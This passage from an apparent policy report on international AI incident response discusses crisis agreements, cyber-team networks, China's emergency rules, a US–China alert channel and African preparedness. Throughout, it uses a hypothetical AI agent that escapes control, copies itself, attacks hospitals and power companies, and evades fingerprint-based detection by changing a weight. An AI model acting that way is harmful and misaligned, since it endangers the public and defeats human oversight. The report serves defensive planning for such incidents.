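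Company teams are full members of FIRST, which makes it a better model for AI than a system for governments alone. A network that includes developers and cloud providers can get evidence directly from those who hold it. But participation is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can keep quiet.

Some of the information cyber teams exchange would also be less useful against an AI agent. These teams often identify a malicious program by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. An agent that altered just one of its billions of weights would change the fingerprint completely. Responders would need other clues, such as the accounts the agent used or the order in which it attacked its targets. Institutes could help most here, because their evaluators have read thousands of transcripts of agents at work.

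### Agreements that wait for a crisis

In the Chatham House study of earlier crises, Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments write agreements now and bring them into force when a crisis makes them politically possible. In their example, the United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which are gases used in refrigerators. This began years before governments were ready to accept such a limit. When they agreed to it in Kigali in 2016, they could move quickly because much of the text already existed.

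A dormant AI agreement would need three features:

- Governments settle its scope, main duties and key terms in advance.
- It consists of separate modules, so that they can activate the parts that fit the crisis.
- It relies on enforcement bodies that already exist, at least at first.

For example, one module might require governments to preserve an escaped agent's logs, and another to share test results. In the hospital case, governments could activate both without activating a module on biological weapons. The draft could also contain "red lines", unacceptable events that trigger particular steps. If an AI system helped someone design a biological weapon, for instance, governments would have to report the threat.

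The ozone example shows that a ready draft can save time in negotiations that last months or years. An agreement that needs ten signatures won't help on the first night of a cyberattack. It would be more useful in the following weeks, while governments are still frightened enough to accept new duties. For the first night, governments need procedures that officials can start on their own authority.

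Wilkinson and colleagues suggest getting such procedures from existing organisations. The Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis and could extend them to shocks caused by AI. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write a protocol for cross-border AI incidents. The board seems more promising because finance ministries and central banks already know how to use it.

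They also want two kinds of private channel. Evaluators and engineers would use expert channels to work out what was happening, as cyber specialists did during WannaCry. Senior officials would use diplomatic back-channels to explain their government's intentions and try to prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a conflict. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

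An AI emergency could easily require both technical and political contact between governments. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American power company, engineers could compare logs and conclude that nobody had ordered the attack. American officials might still suspect a military operation until a sufficiently senior official in Beijing told them it wasn't and offered evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that large diplomatic meetings could move fast enough for this, though they can help governments agree on terms beforehand.

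The most ambitious proposal is for international rapid-response teams that would diagnose the threat and help contain it, much as the WHO brings doctors from several countries to an outbreak. Wilkinson and colleagues consider the Network the most viable future host for the teams because its institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. The teams would start with allies that share intelligence, such as members of the EU, the G7 or Five Eyes.

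Starting with allies would get a team working sooner, since its members could read each other's classified information. But a Five Eyes team would have no one from France, Singapore or Kenya, where the agent in the hospital case is running or doing harm. A better design would have a small, security-cleared team at the centre and a named partner in every member country.

Rehearsing a response takes fewer resources than any of these measures. Chatham House runs scenario exercises for officials, and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, has called for an AI emergency playbook based on existing crisis plans.

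### China's emergency system

China makes many of the leading open-weight models, so a serious incident could well involve one of them. The Network has no Chinese member, but China has done more than most countries to include AI incidents in its national emergency plans. In February 2025, its new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards that need wide monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

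China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, as described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

| Phase | What the guidelines ask of companies that provide AI services |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in emergency measures before anything goes wrong |
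| Monitoring and early warning | Watch continuously for trouble, ideally with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of a model |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly once they identify an emergency |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response afterwards |

The guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They also give China a national scale of four severity levels, while the American agencies are still planning theirs. But the paper finds that Chinese AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes, so officials may be better prepared for a chatbot that spreads forbidden political views than for an agent that copies itself.

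China has some common ground with the United States. The paper defines an AI catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is consistent with both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and California's definition of catastrophic risk. Negotiators could start there, but they would also need a threshold for incidents that haven't yet hurt anyone.

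Other countries can also reach China through its cyber responders. China's national team, CNCERT, helped to write the country's AI safety framework and belongs to FIRST, so a British or Kenyan cyber team can already contact it about an attack, even though China is not in the Network.

### What contact do Washington and Beijing have?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no regular talks followed. Talks on AI resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed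 an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, which could have prevented agreement.

Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for incidents. China confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

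The American announcement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". In US government usage the two terms mean the same thing, but neither country has published a definition for the channel. If American officials reported only attacks by AI agents acting on their own, and Chinese officials also expected to hear about criminals using chatbots, each side could accuse the other of hiding something.

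EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. He also said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, there was no public report that the November round had taken place.

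So far, therefore, the channel has only been promised. China's commerce ministry says the September dialogue was part of the trade talks and follow-up will continue there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is useful because trade officials meet often, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks at a bad moment. Neither government has announced a role for its safety institute, although someone would have to judge whether an alert was credible.

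Even a well-staffed line can fail if one side doesn't pick up. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, also has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. People responding to an AI crisis could use a similar system if an AI agent had hacked their ordinary email.

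Mistrust makes the habit harder to form. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft. American officials may hesitate to tell China that a model can break into a certain kind of power station. The channel will probably work best for incidents already under way that neither side wants.

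When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they still disagreed about international rules. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Trump can consistently support an alert line and reject global rules, because an alert line doesn't regulate anyone.

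### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most countries have no frontier developer. In an emergency, their governments can't order a foreign company to stop its AI agent or prevent a foreign government from switching off a model they rely on. If the US government ordered a company to shut down a model overnight, a Ghanaian clinic that used it to read X-rays might lose the service without warning. Even if the shutdown were the right decision for the world, it could cause a local emergency. An international plan should require advance notice whenever a few hours' delay would be safe.

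*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI safety institute that would test models developed in Africa, study regional risks and represent African priorities abroad. Kenya is the only African member of the Network, and it has no dedicated institute. Of 41 African countries in a global index, only 11 showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

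A lack of computing power is a major obstacle. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its researchers struggle to run large automated tests of frontier models. Segun and colleagues want the new institute to secure access to advanced computers. For emergencies, it might be quicker for richer members to reserve some computing time for African evaluators and agree now on how they would request it.

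The plan also includes an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. It would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, and alert journalists and authorities. That would help if someone used AI to inflame ethnic tensions before an election, but it wouldn't detect an AI agent moving through a hospital's network, which is a job for Africa's existing cyber response teams.

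A shared institute could give African governments more influence over a company in California than they would have by making 55 separate requests. Segun and colleagues propose an annual African Union forum that would negotiate with technology providers for better safeguards. The forum could also ask each provider for an emergency contact and a promise to warn African customers at the same time as American ones. But an institute for the whole continent would take years to build. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities, which could start on a smaller scale.

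### Should the Network have an emergency role?

One reason to give the Network a role in emergencies is that its evaluators have experience with AI agents, which most cyber agencies lack. Several institutes could also examine the same evidence and publish a joint finding. If the US government alone announced that an American company's agent had acted without orders, other governments might doubt it. They would be more likely to believe it if evaluators from Japan, France and Kenya had reached the same conclusion.

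The Network has no staff or budget of its own for coordinating an emergency response. A formal mandate to do so might drive away the United States, whose president opposes global regulation and whose companies make most of the leading models.

This worry leads to the second position, that the Network should stick to measurement so that it survives. Evaluators can keep comparing methods while their governments argue about trade, and the relationships they build would still be useful in a crisis. But politics can still disrupt technical bodies. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Being a technical body also didn't protect UK AISI's access to new models in September.

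Others would rely on cyber agencies and existing international bodies. These already have staff on duty at night, and hospitals know how to reach them. The cyber networks include China, and the WHO could handle an outbreak whether or not AI had helped to cause it. This approach is weakest at dealing with the AI model itself. The WHO can trace a pathogen, for example, but can't tell whether the chatbot that helped design it is giving the same advice to someone else.

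The most practical arrangement is for existing bodies to relay warnings and lead the response, while the Network advises them on AI models. In the hospital case, cyber teams would trace and isolate the machines. On-call evaluators would get the developer's account of the agent, check it as far as they could, and send all four countries the same short assessment. The Network would not need power over companies or governments to do this.

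The members could begin preparing without changing the Network's purpose, since much of the work counts as measurement, including creating a severity scale and a standard form for describing what an agent did. They could test both in a two-hour exercise, with a call to every member at 2 a.m. London time and a fictional agent already out of control in four countries. Cyber agencies and at least one developer should take part, because the evaluators would otherwise be practising with evidence they might not get in a real emergency. The members could then publish how long it took to reach everyone and to agree on what the agent could do.
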